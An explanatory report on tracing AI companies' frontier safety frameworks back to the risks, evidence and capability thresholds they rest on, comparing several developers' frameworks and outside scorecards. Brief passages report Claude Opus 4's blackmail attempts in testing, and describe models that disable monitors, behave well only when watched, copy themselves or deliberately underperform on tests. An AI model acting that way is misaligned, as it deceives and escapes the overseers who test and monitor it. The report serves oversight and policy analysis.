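# Tracing AI safety commitments back to identified risks and their evidence

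## What does it mean to trace a safety commitment back to a risk?

An AI safety commitment is a public promise by a company or government to do something about a danger from AI systems. In a typical commitment, a company promises not to release a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon until protections are in place. Tracing such a promise means following it back to the risk it addresses and the evidence for that risk, and forward to what the company then did.

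### Who writes what

The central document is the frontier safety framework, a company's published policy on how it identifies, assesses and limits severe risks from its frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI calls its own the Preparedness Framework. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), written with guidance from over 100 experts, counted 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. It noted that most such risk management was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to write parts of it into law.

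A developer publishes a system card with a model to report the tests it ran and the safeguards it applied, whereas a framework covers models that may not exist yet. In its 123-page system card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, Anthropic reported that the model showed "concerning behavior", including attempts at blackmail, as Tech Policy Press' *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* recounts.

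A risk report is a periodic argument about how much risk a developer's models pose as a whole. Developers usually write these reports about their own models, but outsiders can write them too. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, assessed the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over four weeks in early 2026 and published the result as its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

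Governments write AI strategies that set out their overall plans for AI, with safety as one of several aims. A ministry or an executive office usually drafts them. In the United States, the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy worked on the AI Action Plan in 2025, and METR was among those who sent the office suggestions.

### From the first policies to the Seoul commitments

METR introduced the idea of a frontier safety framework in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says in *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* that OpenAI published a beta version of its own framework late that year.

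A habit of a few companies became a joint pledge in May 2024, when the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Four more joined later. The text, reproduced in an archive of AI policy documents as AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has eight numbered points, several of which directly concern tracing. The companies undertook to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable unless they reduced it, and to explain how they chose those thresholds. They would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below the threshold. If they changed their approach, they would publish the change and their reasons. According to a closing note, it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold. The companies have therefore already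 promised to disclose much of the information needed to trace their commitments back to risks.

They also promised to publish a framework by the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. By December 2025, 12 of the 20 had done so, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. The other six had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI.

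No later count covers all 20. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine companies on evidence up to 3 June 2026 and found that Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) still had no published framework, about sixteen months after the deadline. It did not assess the other four companies on METR's list, which may have published frameworks since.

Governments have continued to collect pledges. Six developers signed a White House commitment on audits and internal controls in September 2026 (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). In early December, several developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, agreed to ten principles for responsible development (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*).

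A declaration in Paris on 9 November came between the two. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories. They credited the Seoul commitments with laying some of the groundwork, and singled out loss of control over AI systems and misuse in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The developers also promised mechanisms to shut their models down. But the signatories set no shared risk limits, as Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. Mistral signed, while Google and Meta did not.

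### The if-then form

Most frameworks center on a rule that if a model reaches a capability threshold (a stated level of some dangerous ability), a safeguard must follow. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk, such as a filter on harmful requests or tighter security around the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run).

OpenAI's rule for biology and chemistry, which METR quotes, pairs a condition with a commitment. If a model gives a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, compared with what the tools of 2021 could offer, OpenAI will not deploy it until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

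This form is appealing because it lets a company settle its response before the danger arrives and before a finished product is waiting for release. Outsiders can also check whether the model crossed the line and whether the safeguard followed. They have two judgments to check, though. The Frontier Model Forum separates the threshold for an ability from a later threshold for going ahead, which depends on the residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards are counted. In OpenAI's rule the ability is fairly concrete, but the decision to go ahead depends on what "sufficiently" means.

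In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at the nonprofit SaferAI used a benchmark that calls for a measurable indicator of the level of risk, another of how well the safeguards work, and an argument for why meeting the second keeps the remaining risk tolerable. For significant decisions such as pausing development, they mostly found phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate". Such wording leaves an outsider with little to check, though there is a case for it because nobody knows exactly what the next model will be able to do, and the researchers grant that it may be pragmatic. Some frameworks don't state a triggering condition at all. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve, with Cohere, Naver and Nvidia the exceptions.

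### The chain of links

An if-then rule is in the middle of a six-link chain. The earlier links cover what led the company to worry about that ability, and the later ones cover what happened after it wrote the rule down. The Seoul signatories promised something that bears on each link.

| Link | What the record has to show | Where an outsider would look | What the companies promised at Seoul |
|---|---|---|---|
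| Risk | Which harm the commitment answers, and how a model could contribute to it | The framework | To assess the risks of their models |
| Evidence | Why the company thinks the harm is possible | The framework and the research it cites | To explain how they decided on thresholds |
| Threshold | The level of ability at which something must change | The framework | To set thresholds for intolerable risk |
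| Verdict | Whether a particular model has crossed the threshold, and on which tests | The system card or risk report | To assess whether a model has breached a threshold |
| Safeguard | What the company put in place, and when | The system card or risk report | To say how they will keep risks within the thresholds |
| Revision | What changed in the commitment, when and why | Successive versions of the framework | To publish changes and the reasons for them |

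A commitment's provenance is the record of which risk it addresses, what evidence it was based on, who decided it and when. Companies would recognise most of this chain. *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a brief from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, covers nearly the same sequence, from identifying risks to updating the framework. It has no separate entry for evidence; the Forum only asks companies to give a rationale for their thresholds.

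According to an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), many frameworks do not explicitly link the capabilities they cover to any potential real-world impact. Readers of such a framework learn which capabilities the company is watching for but have to guess what harm those capabilities could cause.

The other links depend on revision, because a verdict on a model makes sense only against the version of the policy in force when the company reached it. METR's *Published company policies* archives nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, four of them from February to May 2026.

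### Backward and forward

A hypothetical company, Larkfield, commits in its framework that if a model can guide a first-year biology student through growing a dangerous virus, the company will block virology requests before release. Larkfield then releases a model with a virology filter.

Backward tracing starts from the filter. According to the system card, Larkfield added it because the model had passed a test of laboratory guidance. That result is the verdict. The test belongs to the framework's threshold about the first-year student. A footnote there cites the evidence, a trial in which students with an AI model got further than students with a search engine. The risk, an epidemic started by an amateur, is on the framework's first page. Without the footnote, readers would know what triggers the filter but not why Larkfield set the threshold at a first-year student rather than a doctoral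 one.

Forward tracing starts from the epidemic and proceeds through the threshold and the verdict on every model Larkfield has released, to the filter and any later change in the rule. It can reveal risks that have no safeguard, which backward tracing misses because it starts from the safeguards. Suppose Larkfield's first page also lists attacks on power grids as a severe risk, but no threshold or safeguard for them appears anywhere. Only forward tracing would find that gap. Backward tracing reveals safeguards with no stated reason, which a company can drop without anyone outside knowing what protection was lost.

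### Traceable, kept, adequate

A safety commitment is traceable if its links to a risk and the evidence for that risk are on record, kept if the company did what it promised, and adequate if doing so would keep the risk at an acceptable level. These are separate properties, although it is easy to assume that a traceable commitment is also adequate.

A safety commitment can be traceable, kept or adequate without being either of the other two. Suppose Larkfield publishes everything, including the student trial and the test result, but admits in the system card that the filter misses nine in ten harmful requests and went live a week after the model. The commitment is traceable, but Larkfield broke it, and it was too weak to begin with. If Larkfield instead has the same filter running on release day, as promised, but has never published a reason for the threshold, the commitment is only kept.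 If Larkfield designs a filter that would stop almost every harmful request, but publishes no reasons and releases the model without the filter, the commitment is only adequate.

These distinctions also hold in real cases, though less neatly. It is easy to check whether a company kept the Seoul promise to publish a framework, because the promise had a date and a product, and anyone can see that Mistral did not deliver. OpenAI has published its thresholds, and it says that it maintains a threat model for each risk area (a description of who or what could cause the harm, by which steps, and where a model would make a difference). Yet the Future of Life Institute (2025) noted in an earlier grading sheet that OpenAI had not included how it defined those thresholds. OpenAI may have kept every rule that depends on them, but an outsider still cannot say why they are set where they are.

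Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve published safety frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. The scores measure what companies wrote down, and the researchers warn that practice may differ, so a low score isn't evidence that a company broke a commitment. A separate study, cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2025* update, found that companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly. They did best on marking AI-generated content and worst on securing model weights.

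### The outsider test

In the rest of this report, a commitment is fully traceable if a careful outsider could reconstruct each link between it and the risk using only public documents. We assume the outsider has time and can follow a technical report. We assess each link separately because a commitment can have a well-documented threshold but no public evidence behind it, and commitments are often only partly traceable.

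People can do this kind of reading in practice. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies on 65 criteria and published their reasoning and supporting quotations for each of the 780 scores, so that others could check them. However, they read only frameworks, and the verdict and safeguard links are mostly in other documents.

The test deliberately uses only public documents, which makes it harsh. The Seoul signatories reserved the right to withhold details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information, so long as the harm of publishing outweighed the benefit to society. A link that fails the test may therefore rest on excellent private evidence, but outsiders have to take the company's word for it. A company or its assessor can at least say how much is missing. In its risk report on the four developers, METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies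 had redacted nothing else important to its conclusions.

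## Why do the labs' frameworks cover some risks and not others?

A company's framework sets thresholds and promises safeguards only for the risks the company chooses to include. Some harms that people already blame on AI are left out. The Future of Life Institute described a growing number of lawsuits, against companies including OpenAI and Google, alleging that chatbots encouraged or affirmed users' self-harm before their suicides. Neither OpenAI nor Google lists self-harm among the risks in its framework.

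A company may have good reasons to leave a risk out of its framework. A short list focuses attention on the worst dangers, and another team or policy may deal with the rest. But outsiders can judge those reasons only if the company states how it chose which risks to include and what evidence it used.

### Which risks the companies name

The table compares six frameworks. The entries for OpenAI and Meta come from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. Those for Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI come mostly from the Future of Life Institute's June 2026 summaries. The entries for Cohere, a smaller Canadian developer, come from Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI and from METR. The last column also uses SaferAI's scores. The scores for Anthropic and Google DeepMind are for earlier versions of their frameworks.

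| Developer and version | Risks covered | Rule for choosing them | Sources the company names | Reasons for leaving risks out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.2 (April 2026) | CBRN weapons, sabotage by AI systems, automated research | Harm at the extreme end, such as threats to human existence | Literature reviews, experts, its own research and monitoring | Some |
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Five criteria | Its own research, outside experts, industry bodies, the US government | Some, but not criterion by criterion |
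| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 2026) | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research and misalignment | Foreseeable paths to severe harm | Its own risk lists and experts, outside research | Few or none |
| Meta, version 2 (April 2026) | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, loss of control | Four criteria | Workshops with experts, contacts with governments | Gradual or partly reparable harms belong to other processes |
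| xAI (August 2025) | Malicious use, loss of control | For malicious use, a real chance of over 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage | Outside research and experts, for biological and chemical weapons | Few or none |
| Cohere | Risks specific to particular domains, not only catastrophic ones | Likelihood and severity | Its own assessment of its models | Research on some risks is too immature |

The sources are the weakest part of this record. Companies mostly name kinds of source, such as experts or literature, rather than the particular study or incident a reader would need. OpenAI's and Meta's risk tables cite no particular studies or incidents.

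All five of the large developers cover biological or chemical weapons and some way of losing control over AI. They differ on manipulation and cyberattacks. Only Google DeepMind covers manipulation as a category in its main framework, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets no capability threshold for cyberattacks. The lack of a cyberattack threshold looks odd because Anthropic's Mythos system found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities across virtually every major operating system and browser, as the Future of Life Institute recounts. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) also proposed that the law should require developers to test for four catastrophic risks, including offensive cyber operations.

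Anthropic covers cyberattacks in a second document, its Frontier Compliance Framework. It explains there that "catastrophic risk" in its Responsible Scaling Policy refers to the most extreme harms, while the compliance framework covers harms starting at around 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The policy's higher bar may be why it has no threshold for cyberattacks. Someone who looked for a commitment on cyberattacks in the policy alone would wrongly conclude that Anthropic had none.

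OpenAI has also split its commitments. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, covers four risks: cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Anthropic's compliance framework covers essentially the same four, as does the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires signatories always to treat them as systemic risks. OpenAI attributes its list to its own risk assessment, but the match suggests that the code largely determined the list. If so, OpenAI's commitment on manipulation comes from a regulator's decision, and the regulator is more likely than the company to hold the evidence for that risk.

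### OpenAI's five criteria, tested on two risks

OpenAI will treat a capability as a Tracked Category, with thresholds and regular tests, if the risk it creates meets five criteria. OpenAI says it took these criteria partly from Meta.

- **Plausible:** there is an identifiable causal pathway from the capability to a severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
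- **Severe:** the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- **Net new:** nobody could cause the harm at that scale, with that kind of attacker or at that cost, using existing tools (those of 2021, for example) and no frontier AI.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people would feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure could prevent it from following.

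Together, these criteria favor sudden disasters that testing can predict. Cyberattacks, which OpenAI tracks, mostly fit them. The pathway to harm is clear enough, since a model that finds and exploits unknown flaws in well-defended systems could let a single attacker hack military or industrial equipment. The capability can also be measured, at least well enough to act on. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported in August that, after internal tests and expert assessments of its upcoming Astra model, the company could not rule out that the model had reached its highest cyber threshold.

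Cyberattacks meet the other three criteria only on a more generous reading. They already happen, so they count as net new only because OpenAI accepts a new scale, attacker or cost. An attack on a power station would be severe and immediate, but OpenAI's lower cyber threshold covers automating and multiplying existing kinds of attack. OpenAI worries that this "may upset" the balance between attackers and defenders, but it doesn't estimate how that would lead to thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

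OpenAI's first framework covered persuasion, but its second does not. OpenAI said it would instead handle the risk through its Model Spec (its published rules for how models should behave), limits on the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations into misuse. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, quotes the company's reason that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". OpenAI did not explain which criteria they fail, and Stelling and colleagues found that it did not explain this for its other exclusions either.

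From the outside, persuasion looks like a plausible route to harm, since OpenAI's governance framework describes influence operations and election interference. The risk also seems as new as that of AI-enabled hacking, because a model could produce tailored propaganda at a scale and cost that no human staff could match. Its severity is harder to establish. A manipulated election can do enormous damage, but it would be hard to trace thousands of deaths to one. However, the top persuasion threshold in OpenAI's first framework described a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests, and it is hard to imagine such a model being harmless.

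That leaves two more likely reasons. Persuasion usually works slowly, which counts against including it under the last criterion, although a stolen election is hard to reverse. Persuasion is also hard to measure. OpenAI says it is still in the early stages of assessing manipulation, and that monitoring after release addresses many of these risks better than testing before release does. Favoring monitoring is reasonable for influence operations, because they depend on what a user does over weeks and across many accounts.

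But the difficulty of measuring persuasion does not explain why OpenAI dropped it altogether, because the same revision created a second tier, Research Categories, for capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but do not yet meet the criteria. OpenAI put nuclear and radiological weapons there, as well as models that copy themselves and models that deliberately underperform on tests. Persuasion seems to belong there too. thezvi found OpenAI's argument for removing it unpersuasive and wrote that the need for a wider response from society did not excuse the company.

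Fortune (2025) reported that the revision split AI safety and security experts, and that those who praised it welcomed the clearer risk categories. OpenAI used its own criteria to explain why it made AI self-improvement a separate category, saying that a rapid, hard-to-track acceleration in AI capabilities would be a distinct risk that was plausible, net new and potentially irremediable. A similar explanation of its decision on persuasion would have let outsiders see the reasoning they disagreed with.

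### Meta's threat scenarios

Meta uses four criteria similar to OpenAI's. It has no separate criterion for measurability, but it counts a risk as plausible only if it can simulate at least one scenario for that risk, which has much the same effect. Meta adds a step-by-step link from each harm to the abilities it tests for. It starts with eight catastrophic outcomes (three in cybersecurity, three in chemistry and biology, and two in loss of control) and gives each at least one threat scenario, which is a way AI could help cause the outcome. For each scenario, it lists example abilities that a model would need.

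One outcome is the spread of known, medium-impact biological or chemical weapons to people with low or moderate skills. In its first scenario, a small cell gains enough scientific ability to succeed at complex laboratory work. The enabling abilities include graduate-level knowledge of biology and chemistry, and skill at summarizing technical information for non-experts. Readers can therefore connect a biology test in one of Meta's later reports to the outcome it is meant to warn of.

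Coverage also depends heavily on how a company defines its categories, as another scenario shows. Meta counts mass fraud as a cybersecurity outcome, including scams in which AI automates choosing victims, writing messages and gradually winning their trust. These scams rely on persuasion, so Meta covers at least this kind of persuasion and OpenAI does not, even though their criteria are almost the same. Meta includes it because it started from a concrete loss (money taken from victims), whereas OpenAI was judging a broad ability.

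Meta's scenarios are not themselves evidence, though. Meta gives no probabilities for them and withholds the detailed steps while it works out how to balance transparency against security. For evidence, Meta says that its own experts assessed the risks and that it consulted governments and outside specialists, among whom it admits there is "quite considerable divergence" about how AI will develop.

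Loss of control, which Meta presented as a new section in the 2026 version, is the least certain. Meta watches for two failures that many routes to catastrophe would have to include, rather than trying to list the catastrophes that loss of control could cause. In the first, people can no longer evaluate a system's safety before deployment, which could happen if AI-driven research produced new capabilities faster than the company could test them. In the second, people can no longer monitor the system in operation, which could happen if a model disabled its monitors or learned to behave well only when watched. Meta states in a footnote that it assumes catastrophic harm would eventually follow, so critics can dispute that assumption directly.

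### Reasons for leaving a risk out

Cohere is unusual in rejecting particular risks by name. It excludes radiological and nuclear risks, as well as autonomy and self-replication (a model acting on its own or copying itself). Its reason, quoted by Stelling and colleagues, is that studies of how likely these capabilities are to arise and cause harm are "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency". Cohere adds that these studies often lack clear threat models or developed methods because the field is so young.

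Cohere gives a real reason that outsiders can check, which is more than most companies offer. But the reason concerns the state of the research rather than the size of the risk, and immature studies are no better evidence that self-replication is unlikely than that it is likely. OpenAI looked at much the same immature field and made self-replication a subject for further research instead of excluding it. Cohere might have a stronger case if its own models are too weak for self-replication to be a concern, but it doesn't argue that in the quoted passage. This kind of reason also goes out of date as the research matures, so a company that relies on it ought to say when it last reviewed the research.

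OpenAI explains its treatment of nuclear weapons more fully. In its governance framework, it notes that building a working weapon takes a great deal of expertise, much of it classified, as well as fissile material and specialized equipment. These are reasons to think that a chatbot would make less difference. OpenAI says it cannot settle the matter itself because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, and that it will keep working on threat models with national security officials. Readers can dispute each part of this explanation separately, but it is harder to find because it is in the legal document.

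A broader objection is that all these lists focus on the wrong risks. A reviewer for the Future of Life Institute criticized an "overly narrow definition of dangerous capabilities" and the lack of discussion of how companies choose risks, and called the focus out of touch with real risks, including deaths. The companies answer that frameworks are only one part of their safety work. OpenAI says it sets a high bar so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that it deals with many lesser harms in other ways. Meta says it also deals with harms that unfold gradually in other ways.

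Leaving some risks out of a framework is reasonable, because a framework that covered every harm would probably cover none of them well. But risks handled elsewhere are harder to trace to commitments. For example, OpenAI's public limits on political campaigning are a safeguard against persuasion. They do not commit the company to test each new model for persuasiveness or to hold it back if the result is bad.

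### What SaferAI found across twelve frameworks

Stelling and colleagues show how common these gaps are. Their 65 criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analyzing them, treating them and governing the process. Within each group, they weighted the criteria by importance. Scores run from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment. Two researchers assigned the initial scores, and two others checked them for consistency.

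Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. OpenAI scored 33%, and G42, an Emirati company, was third with 24%. The study discloses that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the twelve would score 54%, three times the median of 18%, which means much of the shortfall can't be due to missing science. The remaining 46 points are easier to excuse, because SaferAI calls its benchmark aspirational and the benchmark comes from industries that have had decades to develop their methods.

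The median score for identifying risks was 16%. Nine of the twelve companies monitored two to four areas of risk, and most didn't explain their choice. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10% for explaining what they had left out. Cohere gave an explicit reason but scored almost nothing for it, which is harsh. It did get the highest mark for prioritizing risks, because it rates the likelihood and severity of different harms.

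The scores for unknown risks were worse. Nine companies got 0% for having a process to discover kinds of risk that nobody had yet listed, and no company got more than 10%. A company that tests only for known risks can trace every commitment to one of them and still miss a new kind. OpenAI had done better in its first framework, where it promised a dedicated workstream for finding new categories of risk and admitted that its list was "almost certainly not exhaustive".

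Some companies were stronger on threat modeling, with Meta scoring highest at 41%, followed by xAI at 31%. xAI divided the making of a biological or chemical weapon into five steps at which its models should withhold help, and SaferAI considered this the best published example. According to the Future of Life Institute, xAI did nothing comparable for its other risks. No company in SaferAI's study published the probability and severity of the scenarios it had modeled, so outsiders couldn't see why one scenario deserved more effort than another.

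Several of the texts that SaferAI scored are now out of date. It scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026 with a version that dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. It scored version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, which has since gained a new tier of capability levels (Google DeepMind, 2025). Meta's score is for the framework that preceded the one described above. The OpenAI and xAI texts were still current as of June 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute, SaferAI updated its public ratings in July 2026, so the study's percentages reflect its view in 2025, not its latest one.

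The newer texts fill some of the gaps. Meta has added outcomes and scenarios for loss of control, and Anthropic now puts its threat models in risk reports published every three to six months. Anthropic would get little credit for that move in a study limited to frameworks, as SaferAI's was, even if the reports turned out to be better than anything in the old policy.

SaferAI read only frameworks because they are formal commitments, while a system card may describe something a company did once. As a result, breaking a commitment doesn't lower a company's score. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed to sharing evaluation results. They also scored whether a company described a process, not how good the process was, so a company could earn full marks for capability thresholds set so high that no model would reach them. The scores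 also involve judgment, since two careful readers could disagree over whether a vague sentence deserves 25% or 50%.

### Why other scorecards rank the companies differently

The best-known rival to SaferAI's scores is the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. Its July 2026 edition used 37 indicators in six areas, only one of which is safety frameworks. The table shows the safety framework grades from that edition and the December 2025 edition beside SaferAI's scores.

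| Company | SaferAI, overall | SaferAI, identifying risks | AI Safety Index, frameworks, December 2025 | AI Safety Index, frameworks, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | C+ | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | D+ | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | C+ | C |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | D+ | D |

The raters disagree most clearly about how Meta compares with Google DeepMind. SaferAI put Meta a point ahead, while the index placed Google DeepMind well ahead in December and slightly ahead in July, after Meta had rewritten its framework. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard by Zach Stein-Perlman last updated in September 2025, gave Google DeepMind 20% overall and Meta 5%.

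Stelling and colleagues attribute this to differences in what each scorecard counts. Meta made more explicit commitments on risk modeling and on monitoring after release, while Google DeepMind used more phrases like "may be updated if deemed necessary". Other scorecards also count safety research and model cards. This explanation fits AI Lab Watch well, since it rated the companies as a whole.

This explanation is less convincing for the index's framework grades alone, because the Future of Life Institute took its indicators for that area, and some of its evidence, from SaferAI. The grading method probably explains more. SaferAI adds up dozens of small scores with fixed weights. The institute gives the evidence to a panel of experts, who each decide what matters most and give the whole area one letter grade. It then averages the grades. Panelists may also give credit for things outside a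 lab's framework. Z.ai and Alibaba both got a D- for safety frameworks in July, though neither had published one, because reviewers considered their safety teams and the general commitments they had signed.

SaferAI's scores for identifying risks come closest to measuring whether a company explains its choice of risks, though none of these rankings was designed to do that. On those scores, OpenAI moves ahead of Anthropic, while Microsoft, which matches the median overall, drops to 7% and shares last place with Cohere and Naver.

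## Where do the danger thresholds come from?

Once a company has chosen which risks to cover, it has to say how capable a model may become before safeguards are required. In principle, this threshold comes from the company's risk tolerance, which is the largest risk, in probability and severity, that it says it will accept. In aviation, for example, the US Federal Aviation Administration tolerates less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) converts this to one failure for every 114,155 years of flying by a single plane. Engineers can work backward from that limit to how reliable each part has to be.

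Campos and colleagues, who wrote the paper at SaferAI, would like regulators to set the tolerance for AI too, and want developers to publish their own until that happens. A developer that doesn't publish one still has an implicit tolerance, reflected in its choice of safeguards, but outsiders can't tell what it is. When they wrote in early 2025, no AI developer had explicitly set a tolerance of the kind they describe.

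### From a tolerance to a threshold

The hypothetical company Larkfield can show how the calculation works. Every number in this example is invented.

Larkfield decides that its model may add at most five expected deaths a year from biological attacks by people with basic scientific training. (Expected deaths are the probability of an attack times the number of people it would kill, so a 1-in-200 chance of an attack that kills 1,000 counts as five.) It estimates that 20 such people a year will attempt an attack. Each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding without the model and a 20 in 10,000 chance with its full help, and a successful attack kills 1,000 people. The model then adds this much risk:

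*added deaths per year = attempts × share that get past the safeguards × (chance of success with the model − chance without it) × deaths per success*

Without safeguards, the estimate is 20 × 1 × 0.0019 × 1,000 = 38 deaths a year, which is far too many. A filter that stops nine in ten attempts leaves a residual risk of 3.8 deaths a year, so Larkfield can release the model.

The same formula gives the capability threshold. An unfiltered model adds five deaths a year if it raises the chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 3.5 in 10,000, so Larkfield needs a filter for any model that raises it further. For Larkfield's current model, the filter must stop at least 87% of attempts.

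The result is very sensitive to the number of attempts. If 200 people a year tried instead of 20, the threshold would drop to 1.25 in 10,000 and the filter would have to stop almost 99% of them. Larkfield cannot find out which number is right by testing the model.

### Two indicators, one rule

Campos and colleagues turn this reasoning into the two measurements that Stelling and colleagues later looked for in the frameworks. The key risk indicator might be a model's score on a set of tasks, and the key control indicator might be the share of harmful requests that a filter blocks. Each has a threshold. If the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must reach its own. If the company can't meet the control threshold, it must pause development until it can.

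The two thresholds and the tolerance are linked, so fixing any two determines the third. Larkfield could accept a leakier filter only if it also accepted more deaths or a less capable model.

A company can't measure the success rate of real attacks, so it has to use a proxy as its risk indicator, and somebody has to work out what a given score implies about real-world risk. Campos and colleagues suggest asking experts. For example, a structured survey could establish which hacking task a model would have to complete before it raised a criminal group's odds of getting malware into a large company by ten percentage points. That task could then be used to test for that increase in risk.

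Published frameworks often include only part of this rule. Stelling and colleagues graded one framework that named the biology benchmarks the company would run but not the score that would cause concern. In a November 2025 comparison, the Future of Life Institute found no clear mapping from Anthropic's or OpenAI's thresholds to particular tests, and no control indicators in Meta's framework at the time.

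xAI did publish numbers. Its model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. An outsider with the questions could check that, but the institute found that xAI had not tied the figure to any threat scenario. It also measures what the model refuses to do rather than what it could do, so it is closer to a control indicator with no risk indicator beside it. And attackers can ask more than once. At a rate of 1 in 20, someone who tried 20 questions would have a 64% chance of getting at least one answer, if each refusal were independent of the others.

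### Which of Larkfield's numbers real companies publish

The table compares Larkfield's invented numbers with what real companies disclose. It draws mainly on Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version), Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and OpenAI's governance framework.

| Number | Larkfield (invented) | What companies publish |
|---|---|---|
| Risk tolerance | 5 expected deaths a year | No figure in any of the three frameworks |
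| Attempts per year | 20 | No figure, though Google may consider how often related events have happened |
| Chance of success without the model | 1 in 10,000 | No figure |
| Chance of success with the model | 20 in 10,000 | Test scores and some trial results, but no chance of a successful attack |
| Share of attempts that get past safeguards | 1 in 10 | A target for refusals from xAI, but no figure in the three frameworks |
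| Deaths per successful attack | 1,000 | A minimum size for a harm to count, such as OpenAI's 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses |

The last row can mislead because a minimum size, such as "more than 50 deaths", only sets how bad a harm must be to be considered. A tolerance would also set how likely such a harm is allowed to be.

OpenAI says it estimates the severity and probability of harm from CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but its governance framework doesn't include the estimates. Google compares the remaining risk with an "acceptable level" but doesn't define that level or "severe" harm in numbers.

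### Three wordings of one threshold

All three companies have a threshold for models that help people with limited skills or resources make biological or chemical weapons. This threshold is among the most important in the field, and the companies' versions of it differ more than they first appear to.

| Company | Who gets the help | What the help leads to | Baseline for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
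| Anthropic | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree | Making or obtaining, and then using, weapons that could do catastrophic damage | None stated |
| OpenAI | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Creating a known biological or chemical threat | Unlimited use of the tools of 2021 |
| Google | Actors with low to medium resources | More expected harm, on a severe scale, in Google's reference scenarios | A world without generative AI |

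A model that helped someone make a weapon but didn't help them use it could cross OpenAI's threshold but not Anthropic's. Google's version, which also covers radiological and nuclear weapons, is the closest to Larkfield's calculation because it refers to expected harm. But it doesn't include a number for "severe", so outsiders can't do the calculation.

The baseline matters because if a company compared each new model with the last one, a long series of small improvements might never count as significant. OpenAI and Google avoid this by fixing the comparison at a point before today's chatbots. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, which it rewrote in May 2026, also has a fixed baseline, the best AI models of 2023. Its threshold for known weapons only requires that a model "significantly help".

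Google's baseline is fixed, but Google may also consider what other public models can do when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If a rival's model is just as capable and has weaker safeguards, Google reasons that releasing its own adds little risk. That may well be true of any single release, but it again makes the comparison shift as other models are released, which the fixed baseline was meant to prevent.

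### The trials behind the threshold

None of the three companies cites a study alongside this threshold to justify its level. In the 2025 version of its policy, Anthropic said it was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold", as the Future of Life Institute reported. The company shared its list of the specific capabilities that worried it only with selected organizations.

An outsider therefore has to look for the evidence elsewhere. The most direct evidence comes from controlled trials in which some people get an AI model and others get only the internet. Researchers call the difference in their results uplift.

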